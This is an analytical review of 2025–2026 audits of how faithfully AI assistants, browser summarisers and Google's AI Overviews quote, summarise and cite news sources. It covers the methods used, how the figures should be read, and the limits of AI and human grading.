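### Three ways to get a quotation wrong

Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation. Journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of these answers and minor problems in another 28%. The question was whether quotations "accurately reflect the source cited for them", which is a clearer test of faithfulness than the accuracy question.

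When the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, the answer misquoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it quoted her as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 "without any compensation". In the cited BBC article, she said they couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" of that size "with no mitigation".

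The speaker, the sum and the complaint are all correct. Without quotation marks, most of the sentence would be a fair paraphrase, though "compensation" is narrower than "mitigation", which could include phasing in the cuts or offering people other jobs. The quotation marks add the false claim that Graham used these words. If evaluators reduce the sentence to "Graham said members could not bear the cuts", they remove the false claim before anyone checks it. A text search for the quoted words would find the fault immediately. It would also catch two other quotations in the same answer, attributed to Unite and the city council, which the BBC could not find in the cited pages or anywhere else.

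A text search could miss the misquotation in an answer ChatGPT gave Radio-Canada. ChatGPT wrote that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described US measures as a "stupid trade war". His words, in the EBU's English version, were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks. ChatGPT put all three words inside them, and Radio-Canada's reviewer thought the mistake probably came from the outlets' wording.

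A program that ignores punctuation would pass the quotation, because all three words appear in order in one of those reports. To catch the error, it would need to check that the report also puts them inside quotation marks. Translation also complicates the check, because ChatGPT was answering in French and a correct translation of an English remark won't match the original word for word. The error is fairly mild, since few readers would come away with the wrong idea of Trudeau's opinion, but there is a case for counting it because quotation marks indicate the speaker's own words.

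A quotation can match the source article word for word and still be attributed to the wrong person, so a checker must compare the speaker as well as the wording. In an answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, ChatGPT quoted Volodymyr Zelensky as calling Ukraine's minerals agreement with the United States "balanced and fair". The cited article correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister.

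### Did the assistants improve between rounds?

The BBC had already run a smaller study on its own, with answers collected in December 2024. BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers, and found that 13% of quotations credited to BBC articles were either altered or missing from the article (Owen, 2025, for Nieman Lab). The 13% is a share of quotations, while the later study's 12% is a share of answers containing quotations, so we can't compare them to tell whether quoting improved.

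For a fairer comparison, the EBU compared 362 BBC answers from the first round with 237 from the second, including local questions. The share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly 6 to 22 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

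The products and questions also changed between rounds. The BBC used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions of all the assistants in the second. If paid versions are better, the comparison understates the improvement. But the second round's questions had to be chosen further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, on which assistants tend to do badly. That would make the improvement look larger than it was.

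Some of the improvement may reflect better linking. In the first round, 25 BBC answers had no direct link, compared with one in the second. If those 25 had no other significant faults and the BBC counted missing links the same way both times, better linking would explain six or seven of the 14 points.

There appears to have been no newer round of the study. When the EBU called at a Geneva event in July 2026 for AI companies to be held accountable for the accuracy of news answers, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. Those figures describe products from mid-2025, and by the time the study came out, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default.

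### Effects of the prompt and the reviewers

The instruction to use a broadcaster's sources "where possible" may have caused some of the failures. Gemini named the broadcaster as its source without linking to it in 54% of answers, while no other assistant did this in more than 4%. When CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited CBC News three times and gave five links, none of them to CBC. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction in how it worded its answers, without using the broadcaster's sources.

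The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the other assistants received it too and rarely responded this way. But the broadcasters didn't collect answers without it, so we can't tell from the study how often Gemini would invent an attribution for someone who just asked about the fires. Most people probably don't name a broadcaster in their question, so the 54% and the 72% for sourcing shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, at least until someone repeats the test without the instruction.

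In other respects, the set-up probably helped the assistants. The EBU chose questions that as many participants as possible had covered, directed the assistants to that coverage, and had the blocks on their crawlers removed.

The EBU also suggests that the instruction changed the content of the answers. When asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told VRT that his main target was the European Union. This comparison is weak because the answers came from different assistants.

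Journalists reviewing answers about their own outlet's work know the archive and can ask a colleague whether an article exists. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP confirmed with its online team that articles ChatGPT had linked to were never published. But the broadcasters also had an interest in the result. The EBU wanted AI companies to face more scrutiny, and CBC/Radio-Canada was among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names reduced the risk that reviewers would favour one company, but not the risk that they would be hard on all of them. Mixing in a few unlabelled answers written by journalists would have shown how often the same reviewers found fault with competent human work.

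The appendix gives no figure for how often two reviewers agreed. It describes written and video briefings, worked examples, and two rounds of checks. Each broadcaster's project team checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and the right category, and the central team then checked again. These steps would remove unjustified complaints, but they were less suited to finding problems that a reviewer had missed. Journalists reported that one answer could take several hours to check, so having two people review each answer would have taken a lot of time.

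Agreement between reviewers matters because the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated about 120 answers per language, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance would put most results between about 36% and 54%. Either the assistants performed differently across languages and outlets or some reviewers were stricter than others. The study can't distinguish these explanations, but it could have if the four broadcasters that worked in English (the BBC, CBC, Deutsche Welle and NPR) had rated some of the same answers.

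Differences in strictness between broadcasters affect comparisons between assistants less than they affect the overall rate of 45%, because every broadcaster rated all four assistants. The finding that Gemini has a sourcing problem is therefore more reliable than the exact overall rate. The EBU's report contains no replies from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Perplexity.

### A 90% failure rate for election answers

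In May 2026 Forum AI, a startup co-founded by Meta's former head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, published *Introducing NewsBench*, which describes an audit of 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It puts the chance that an answer about the US midterm elections is materially flawed at 90%. Flaws included factual errors, a clear lean towards one party and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets.

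Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Since 90% of election answers failed in some way, the other 54% or so must have failed only on bias or choice of sources. Across all subjects, about 30% of answers had a factual error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. These add up to only 70%, even if no answer failed in more than one way. Either election answers were much more partisan or worse sourced than the rest, or the 90% includes sourcing faults other than citing state-controlled outlets.

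None of these measures tests whether an answer matches the page it cites. Forum AI's source score depends on who published the cited page, so an accurate summary of an article in China's *Global Times* counts against an assistant, while a distorted summary of an article in a reputable newspaper may not. Claude had the best average source score, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim. ChatGPT had errors in about 9% of its answers but cited state-controlled media in 51% of those on foreign policy.

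Some of the errors were also departures from a source. NPR had attributed two quotations about Democrats' use of social media to Adelita Grijalva, but Claude attributed them to the congressman Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. Forum AI correctly counts this as a factual error, but comparing the answer with NPR's report would also have revealed it.

AI judges graded the answers, although Forum AI calls them "expert-judged". Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other specialists helped set the standards. In *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, Forum AI describes turning long interviews with such specialists into grading criteria. The company then adjusted the AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

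Correcting the published rates would require the judges' sensitivity and specificity for each measure, not just that single figure. If the judges wrongly found factual errors in 14% of sound answers, ChatGPT's rate could hardly have been as low as 9%, so the disagreements can't all be factual errors reported by mistake. They may be errors the judges missed, or they may mostly concern neutrality, where experts are more likely to differ.

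Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Bloomberg that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. Its published reply did not address the factual error rate. The other three companies did not comment.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks of a project in which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. For this first report, the charity's team manually annotated repeated answers to 22 questions for which it had prepared benchmark answers. Comparing a chatbot's answer with a benchmark answer shows whether the chatbot is correct and up to date, not whether it follows the page it cites. Several chatbots, for example, presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the country. A chatbot could make that mistake while closely following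 a page about England, especially if the page didn't mention that Scotland had different rules.

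## Automated comparison of browser summaries with the article on the page

Evaluators often have to guess which page an assistant relied on, but the guess is much more likely to be right when someone opens a news article and asks the browser to summarise it. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet all have a built-in assistant that does this, so an evaluator can compare each summary with the article on the page.

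Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They drew 1,000 political articles, dated January 2024 to June 2025, from each of 15 US outlets: five left-leaning (such as MSNBC), five centrist (such as Reuters) and five right-leaning (such as Fox News). In February and March 2026, a program opened each article in three browsers, gave the default command for a summary and saved the result. The researchers logged in to paywalled sites so that the browsers could read whole articles. They kept the 13,777 articles for which all three browsers returned a valid summary, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

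Even in this set-up, a summary can come from somewhere other than the page. Chrome sometimes returned a plausible summary when a CAPTCHA, a test to check that a visitor is human, was blocking the article. The researchers searched screenshots for typical CAPTCHA wording and discarded 628 summaries from Chrome and seven each from Edge and Comet. The published rates therefore leave out an especially bad kind of failure, in which the assistant summarises an article it can't access.

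### Two steps to a label

Xia and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.5 for both steps of the labelling. It first turned each summary into a list of sentences that make sense alone, replacing pronouns with names and bullet points with full sentences. They instructed it to keep the summary's sentence boundaries, attributions and hedges, and to add nothing from its own knowledge.

GPT-5.5 then received the article and labelled each sentence. A sentence was supported if the article supported every fact in it, contradicted if the article conflicted with any of them, and unverifiable if the article conflicted with none but did not support them all. Splitting the summaries into claims would probably have given higher support rates, because a single unsupported detail kept a whole sentence from counting as supported.

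Human annotators checked both the rewriting and the labelling. One accepted 204 of 206 rewritten sentences. To check the labels, the researchers took 880 sentences from 90 summaries of 30 articles. Two annotators independently labelled 269 of these sentences and agreed on 87% of them, with a kappa of 0.67. They settled their differences, and one of them labelled the rest. GPT-5.5 matched the final human labels on 94% of the 880 sentences. By the human labels, 18.5% of the sampled sentences were unsupported, close to GPT-5.5's average of 17.2% for the full set of summaries.

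### Results for the three browsers

The first three columns average the summaries' individual scores.

| | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| All three | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Edge's summaries had the highest share of supported sentences on average, but Comet was much more likely to produce a summary with no unsupported sentences. An editor who wants summaries that need no correction might therefore prefer Comet. Comet's summaries may be shorter, leaving fewer sentences that could be unsupported, or its unsupported sentences may be concentrated in fewer summaries.

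Support hardly varied with the outlet's political leaning. It varied more between individual outlets, from 79.0% for Fox News to 87.0% for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, but the left-leaning *Guardian* was close to Fox News at 79.6%.

Xia and colleagues conclude that browser summaries are more accurate than earlier BBC and EBU audits of chatbots had suggested. That is plausible, because a browser assistant doesn't have to find the article or choose between sources. But the figures don't show how large the difference is, because the EBU's 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind, while the 82.8% is an average share of sentences. About 73% of the browser summaries contained at least one unsupported sentence, though many of those faults were too small for the EBU to have called significant.

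### What "accuracy" means here

The paper uses "accuracy" to mean the share of sentences that the source article supports, whether or not they are true. One article gave the title of a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US government scientist, as "He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not", which is the name of a chapter. A browser's summary gave the book's real title, *On Call*. That sentence was counted as contradicted by the article and lowered the browser's accuracy score, whereas repeating the article's mistake would have counted as accurate.

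About 85% of the failures (14.7 of 17.2 percentage points) are unverifiable sentences, which may be true or false. To find out what had gone wrong, an annotator sorted all 163 unsupported sentences in the sample of 880 by type.

| Type of fault | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution error | 11 | 40 | One advocate's forecast of about 200 immigration agents in Chicago, credited to several advocates and local officials |
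| Overinterpretation | 0 | 37 | A list of removed books based on keywords "related to gender and diversity", which the article only implied |
| Inaccurate wording | 6 | 21 | Trump "has not attempted" to reconcile with Nikki Haley, when the article said he had made few attempts |
| Accurate added context | 0 | 19 | The stock indexes Sensex and Nifty described as Indian |
| Material from elsewhere on the page | 0 | 19 | A fire placed in Redwood City, named only in the title of an embedded video |
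| Made-up claim | 1 | 8 | Trump withheld the names of target cities "due to security concerns" |
| Correction of the article | 1 | 0 | The title of Fauci's book |
| **Total** | **19** | **144** | |

Of the 163 sentences that failed, only 20 (about 12%) did so because they added accurate context or corrected the article. Another 19 drew on text on the page outside the article. Those 19 would have passed if the summaries had been compared with the whole web page, and the sample's support rate would have risen from 81.5% to 83.6%. Whether they should pass depends on what the user thinks "this page" means, though the user can at least find text such as a video title on the screen.

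Attribution errors were the largest group, at 51 sentences. They often arose when an assistant merged two statements, turning "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". Most counted as unverifiable because the article didn't rule out that both people had said both things. The paper treats these errors as less serious than inaccurate wording. A news editor might well disagree, since the summary credits people with statements that the article doesn't show them making.

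Xia and colleagues stress that made-up claims were rare, at an estimated 0.9% of all sentences. The nine in the sample each appeared in a different summary, so 10% of the 90 summaries contained a claim that the article neither stated nor implied. With so few summaries, the true share of summaries containing such a claim could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%.

A claim labeled "made-up" can also be true. The one made-up claim among the contradicted sentences was about proceedings in Michigan over "fake electors" who had backed Trump in 2020. The article didn't mention these proceedings, but Michigan's attorney general had charged 16 people in 2023 over false electoral certificates. "Unverifiable" would have been the better label, because an article that omits a case doesn't contradict it. The claim may have come from the assistant's training data or from a link on the page.

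### Changes that leave every sentence supported

A news report about a fire began by saying that the fire was under control and then explained where it had started. The browsers' summaries said first that a fire had broken out and only then gave the reassuring news that firefighters had controlled it. The article supported each sentence in the summaries, but the summaries were labelled as more fearful than the article.

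Xia and colleagues scored each article and each summary separately, then compared the scores to detect changes like this. GPT-5.2 rated ideological slant on a five-point scale from far left to far right, the stance towards each US party as negative, neutral or positive, and anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. A smaller program trained on news posts classified whether the language was negative, and another program rated writing quality.

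| | Articles with this quality whose summaries had less of it | Articles without it whose summaries gained it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Negative language | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The browsers reduced all four qualities more often than they introduced them. Even so, about 69% of the slanted articles had summaries that were at least as slanted. The summaries were also clearer and less personal in tone than the articles, but 78% of the most engaging articles had duller summaries.

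Labelling error probably explains some of the softening. If GPT-5.2 mistook a neutral article for a slanted one and then labelled its summary correctly, the summary would appear to have reduced the slant. The researchers tested the labels on only 25 articles and their 75 summaries. Agreement with a human annotator ranged from 74% for fear to 92% for the stance towards Democrats. Error is unlikely to explain most of the reduction in slant, though, because similar mistakes on the summaries would have made many neutral articles appear to gain a slant, and only about 5% did.

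An earlier comparison found that AI summaries could add an interpretation. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for *framing*, choices of emphasis or wording that steer readers towards one view of an event. They analysed 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from XSum, written by 27 systems. A BBC journalist wrote that, according to a study, donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. One system instead wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". In political news, about 53% of the journalists' sentences were framed, and the rate was higher for nearly all the larger models.

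The two results are compatible. Pastorino and Moosavi compared AI summaries with a journalist's one-sentence summary, while the browser study compared them with the full article, which has much more room for opinion and loaded language. The phrase "growing scandal" also frames a story without being left-wing or right-wing, so a measure of partisan slant could miss it. The framing study also used older models. Three language models did most of its labelling, and their agreement with expert judgements had a kappa of 0.62.

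### Why articles favourable to Republicans changed more

The browsers did not soften all political positions equally. The percentages below are the shares of articles whose summaries took a more neutral stance.

| Article's stance | Articles | All three | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Opposes Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
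| Favours Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Opposes Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |

The summaries were nearly twice as likely to tone down an article that praised Republicans as one that criticised them, but there was hardly any difference between articles that praised Democrats and those that criticised them.

To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries. They found that praise often depended on upbeat framing or one-sided quotation, which is easily lost in a summary. Criticism more often consisted of specific complaints about a policy or a politician, which a summary has to include to convey what the article is about. Articles critical of Republicans tended to focus on that criticism throughout. Criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, so a summary could omit it along with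 other minor points. The labels fit this account, since 27% of the articles that opposed Democrats also favoured Republicans, while 14% of those that opposed Republicans also favoured Democrats.

This explanation plausibly accounts for the gap between praise and criticism of Republicans, which appeared in all three browsers, but it can't fully explain Edge's results. On the separate scale of ideological slant, Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while the two rates were almost equal in Chrome (28% and 30%) and Comet (19% and 21%). All three browsers summarised the same articles, so differences between left-leaning and right-leaning articles should have affected all of them.

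Edge usually introduced a summary as "clear, concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content. They can't tell whether the cause is the model, Microsoft's instructions to it or a safety policy, because none of these is public.

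The outlet may also influence the summary. Among ideologically neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. Among neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. An assistant could be reacting to the name of the site, or the articles could contain differences too small to show up on the five-point scale. Giving the assistants the same article under different outlets' names would help separate these explanations.

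### Omission

A support rate can't detect what a summary leaves out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves no text in the summary for a checker to inspect. Finding omissions requires a comparison that starts from the article, as in the coverage formula, or a judgement like the EBU's rating for missing context.

Xia and colleagues came across omissions when they read summaries that were more negative than their articles, though they didn't measure omission directly. An MSNBC article spent 20 paragraphs on a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks", a share of the money saved by Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, quoting both sides and working through the sums. The summaries opened by stating flatly that the payments were almost certainly not going to happen. More generally, the summaries kept an article's doubts and criticism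 but dropped most of the context that had tempered them. A three-sentence summary can therefore give a much bleaker picture than the article, even when the article supports each sentence.

Counting names and numbers is a cruder but more systematic way to measure omission. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, used 1,700 articles from the Danish news agency Ritzau that journalists had adapted for their own outlets. For each adaptation, they gave the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 the agency article and the outlet's name, and asked it to rewrite the article.

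| Missing from the new version | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and organisations | 25.4% | 11.8% |
| Numbers | 14.8% | 11.3% |

Lack of space is a poor explanation for the model's omissions, because it was told to write an expansive article as long as the original. In the study's wider simulations, DeepSeek's articles were longer than human-written ones but contained fewer names and numbers. The comparison with journalists is still not quite fair, since the model had to restructure the text, while a journalist adapting agency copy may change very little. The model made fewer omissions when prompted to edit lightly or preserve the facts. The counts also give every name equal weight, whether it belongs to a minister or a passer-by.

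Human summaries can help show what matters in an article. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) used a program to identify the events in 33 Norwegian news articles, in three human summaries of each, and in summaries by six fairly small open models. At least 93% of the types of event in each model's summaries also appeared in the articles, but the models covered only 44% to 85% of the types of event in the human summaries. So a summary can stay within the article and still miss what a human reader considered the main story. The lower scores were partly due to models mentioning fewer events. People also disagree about what matters, and without a score for how well one human summary matches another, it is hard to say how much of the gap is a fault in the models' summaries.

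Karkehabadi and colleagues tried to detect omissions without a human-written summary by altering one fact in the source and estimating how strongly the summary depends on it. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method did not reliably distinguish a missing fact from a reworded one. After they adjusted for paraphrase, it scored between 0.59 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Is a more neutral summary better?

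Xia and colleagues count a reduction in slant or anger as a shift in the "desirable direction". They also acknowledge a drawback, because a journalist's tone can convey how urgent or important an event is, and openly partisan language shows readers where the writer stands.

There is a good case for their view when the reader mainly wants to know what happened. Suppose a columnist writes that a council's "shameful" vote will close the local swimming pool. A reader interested in the vote loses nothing if the summary leaves out "shameful". If the summary repeated the word without attribution, it would present the columnist's opinion as fact.

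But removing loaded words doesn't make a one-sided article balanced. If the columnist never mentioned that repairs would cost £2 million, a faithful summary can't mention it either. The reader sees what looks like an ordinary news report of a council closing a pool for no apparent reason, without even the word "shameful" to show that the writer had taken a side.

Emotional language can also be part of the news. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) discusses an article that quotes campaign groups strongly condemning a US climate plan. A summary saying that the groups "criticized the US plan" would be accurate but would lose the force of their words. The researchers had Llama-3-70B summarise 60 articles in which people had marked morally charged words. The summaries kept an average of 5.9 of those words with an ordinary prompt, and 10.0 when the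 prompt listed the words and asked the model to preserve them. Readers' average rating of how well the summaries preserved the moral framing rose slightly, from 3.15 to 3.33 out of 5. The score from QAFactEval, which uses questions and answers to check whether the article supports the summary, barely changed, from 3.76 to 3.72. A summary can therefore keep much more of an article's moral language with little loss of support, and a developer tracking only the support score would miss the difference.

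A summary can report a slanted view without adopting it by attributing it to the writer. Comet did this with an article defending Trump, saying that the article "argues" that blaming him was misleading. Edge said that the same article "discusses whether" he was responsible, and only then mentioned its criticism of the other side. Edge's version describes an argument as a discussion, so it might well fail the test in the AIS instructions of whether the source would agree with the interpretation. When the user has asked for a summary of a specific article, leaving out or blurring its main argument is a departure, even if the result is more even-handed.

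The slant scores can't distinguish a summary that attributes the article's opinions from one that omits them. GPT-5.2 rated ideological slant under instructions to ignore views that a text merely quotes or describes. "The columnist calls the vote shameful" could therefore receive the same neutral label as a summary that never mentions the columnist's opinion. The 30.8% reduction in slant may come partly from careful attribution and partly from omitted arguments. An evaluator could tell the two apart by including the article's main argument among the points a summary must cover.

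## Checks of search answers against the pages they cite

A search engine's AI answer may draw on any page on the web, unlike a browser's summary of the page on screen, so evaluators usually check it against the pages it cites. Most of the 2026 audits examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The best-known audit scored each answer separately for correctness and for whether the cited pages supported it.

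### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

*The New York Times* asked Oumi, a startup that offers tools for building AI models, to run the test. Oumi used SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. Webb (2026) describes the steps in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program typed each question into Google, expanded the AI Overview, took a screenshot and converted it to text. It then collected the passages the overview linked to. GPT-5 judged whether the overview was correct by comparing it with SimpleQA's answer. Oumi's checker, HallOumi++, compared each claim in the overview with the cited passages.

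Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions. It repeated them in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. Oumi could assess both correctness and support from the cited pages for 1,609 of the February answers.

| | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
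| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The cited passages didn't fully support 57% of the correct answers. The 1,609 answers contained 4,876 claims, about three each. The passages supported 67% of all the claims, including about 68% of those in correct answers and about half of those in incorrect ones.

Webb calls an answer "trustworthy" if it is correct and fully supported. By that definition 61% of the answers were untrustworthy, not the 50% in his title.

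### The unsupported claims may be true

GPT-5 checked only the fact the question asked for. Nobody checked the other claims, so the 842 correct answers with unsupported claims could contain harmless background, serious mistakes or both. In at least one answer that would pass as correct, Google gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*.

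A claim can also be false when the cited page supports it. The *Times* article, which also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes how the BBC podcaster Thomas Germain, as a trick, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs. A day later, Google also ranked him first and mentioned his win. Comparing that answer with the cited page would not have revealed the error.

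In another case, Google linked to the right page but contradicted it. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview said there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among 165 inductees. Checking either the answer's correctness or its support would have caught the error.

### Did support fall when Google changed models?

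Oumi could compare the two rounds on only 158 questions, those for which it had reliably collected the overview and its citations both times.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The *Times* reported that 37% of *correct* answers were "ungrounded" in October and 56% in February. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* and Search Engine Land repeated this. But those percentages are shares of all 158 answers, including the incorrect ones. Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% (37/89) to about 60% (56/94). The rise is nearly the same size, but both levels are higher than the newspaper reported. The comparison also covered less than 4% of the 4,326 searches, though readers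 could easily have assumed it covered all of them.

The rise from 37% to 56% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 158 questions. Treating the two rounds as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 30 percentage points for the increase. The rise in correct answers from 89% to 94% could be due to chance in a sample this small, but the full set of searches shows a similar improvement.

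It is less clear that Gemini 3 departed further from its sources. Its overviews may have been longer, giving each more chances to include an unsupported claim, but Webb doesn't give the number of claims per answer for each model. Google may also have changed how it chose the passages to link to. In either case, a higher rate of correct answers came with a lower rate of fully supported ones, as it did for the Gemini models on the FACTS tests.

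### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes". The company said SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. It also objected to using one AI to grade another, according to Ortiz in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*.

Webb replies that Google prefers its own version of SimpleQA, which has corrected answers and about a quarter of the questions. Webb also says that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three points, so errors in SimpleQA probably don't change the 91% much. They can't affect the 67%, because HallOumi++ compared claims with the cited passages, not with SimpleQA's answers.

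Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. OpenAI accepted a question only if it had a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time and if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had got it wrong. The first condition rules out most questions about developing stories, so the test could hardly produce an out-of-date answer like Copilot's on NATO, which is a typical failure with news. The second condition makes the questions unusually hard, although OpenAI meant them for models without web access and Google's system could look the answers up. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's complaint about the questions was "somewhat valid", but also that outside evaluation was crucial. The 67% therefore applies to obscure trivia, and quoting it as the rate for news would be a mistake.

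### How strict was the checker?

Oumi responds to the objection about AI grading AI by saying that people checked a sample by hand. They examined 25 correct overviews and found that HallOumi had no false positives and a false negative rate of about 3%. At three claims per overview, that is about 75 claims, perhaps 50 supported and 25 unsupported. Finding no errors among 25 to 50 claims is compatible with a true error rate of 6%, or even 11%.

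Oumi (2025) released the original HallOumi as an open model with eight billion parameters. For each claim, the model returns a confidence score, the sentences it relied on and an explanation. Oumi trained it to make no assumptions when judging support. On Oumi's own benchmark, its balanced accuracy was 74.8%, against 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. HallOumi++, which Oumi has not released, adds labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge". Webb doesn't explain which of these count as unsupported, and the choice could change the result considerably.

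Researchers outside the company have tested HallOumi's public classifier, a version that doesn't point to evidence or explain its verdicts. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used it on AI Overviews for health questions. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, it classified a statement as unsupported that the person had judged supported. It passed only 76% of the statements that people considered supported, and correcting for its errors raised the measured share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%.

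If HallOumi++ made errors at the same rates, the same correction would raise Oumi's 67% to about 86%, so a third of claims could look unsupported when the true figure is closer to a seventh. This is only an illustration, because HallOumi++ is a newer model and checked different material.

Many of Google's links lead to a particular passage within a page, and Oumi gave its checker, HallOumi++, only those passages. A claim could therefore count as unsupported even if the next paragraph of the article confirmed it. Because Google chose the passage and readers see it after clicking, this method tests whether the link supports the claim, but it overstates how far the answer departs from the article. Webb acknowledges that Google's system may have used other parts of the page, or pages it didn't cite.

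### Trending searches and whole pages

An audit that used questions much closer to the news found a lower rate of unsupported claims. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, a period that included the Oscars and the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of these searches. The language model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited.

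The cited pages supported 89.0% of the 98,020 claims, didn't address 7.0%, and contradicted 2.7%. For example, one overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon that would not enter orbit. For another 1.4%, the sources disagreed with each other. One overview dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024, as Netflix did, but it also cited *The Hollywood Reporter*, which gave 2023. Xu and colleagues count such claims as failures, although an evaluator who had only the Netflix page would have marked this one as supported.

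One audit found unsupported claims three times as often as the other, but their results for whole answers are almost the same. Xu and colleagues found every claim supported in only 41.9% of overviews, and 39% of the answers in Oumi's test were correct and fully supported. Xu and colleagues extracted about 13 claims per overview and Oumi about three, so each overview in Xu's audit had many more chances to fail. A headline that half of AI Overviews contain unsupported claims would be roughly right for both audits, despite the gap in their claim-level results.

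Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's labels, and 98 matched the final human label. The extraction step missed about one fact in six. Some of the 11% of claims counted as unsupported may well have had support, because Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every failed claim in the answers that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5%.

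In the climate category, only 48% of claims appeared supported, mainly because many searches were for weather forecasts, which had changed by the time the program collected the cited pages hours or days later. News evaluators will often face the same problem, because newspapers update their live pages too. An evaluator who doesn't save the page when the answer appears may blame the assistant for a difference caused by an editor's update.

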